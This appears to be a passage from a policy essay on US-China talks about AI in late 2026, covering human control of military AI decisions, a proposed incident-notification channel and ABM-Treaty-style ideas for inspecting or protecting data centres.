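On 10 November, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and to discuss keeping people in control of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, public statements still left out who would staff the incident channel and what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

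Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to stay under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent said the presidents had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That agreement limits how armies use AI but doesn't affect how anyone protects a laboratory.

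Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them. The announcement was still a notable change, since he had long resisted new rules. In the same remarks he said he would penalise American companies that tried to build data centres abroad. If he does, more of the largest American sites will be in the United States, where an agreement with China could cover them without a third country's consent.

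VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that experts expect the two countries to agree soon on, at most, a way to notify each other about incidents, not comprehensive rules for AI. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's modest results might already be close to the most the US-China relationship would allow. He said China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up. A government in that position might be reluctant to give up bunkers it may want later.

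A country that agreed to limit its data centres' defences would want something in return. In 1972 each superpower accepted limits on its defences while the other froze its missile launchers. For AI, a rival might promise not to attack data centres that pass an inspection, but that would require an inspection system. Military negotiators may be better placed than trade officials to arrange such an exchange, since it involves missiles and air defences. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin agreed in November to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks, though KJZZ reports no concrete result.

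The incident channel could still help with a modest version of the idea. The ABM Treaty's commission gave each side somewhere to ask about a suspicious building before accusing the other of cheating. If American satellites saw a very large hole beside a Chinese data centre, or the reverse, the government that spotted it could use a working channel to ask what it was for, although no published list of incidents to report includes excavations. According to Paul Triolo, a technology-policy specialist whom VOA interviewed, both countries would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on.
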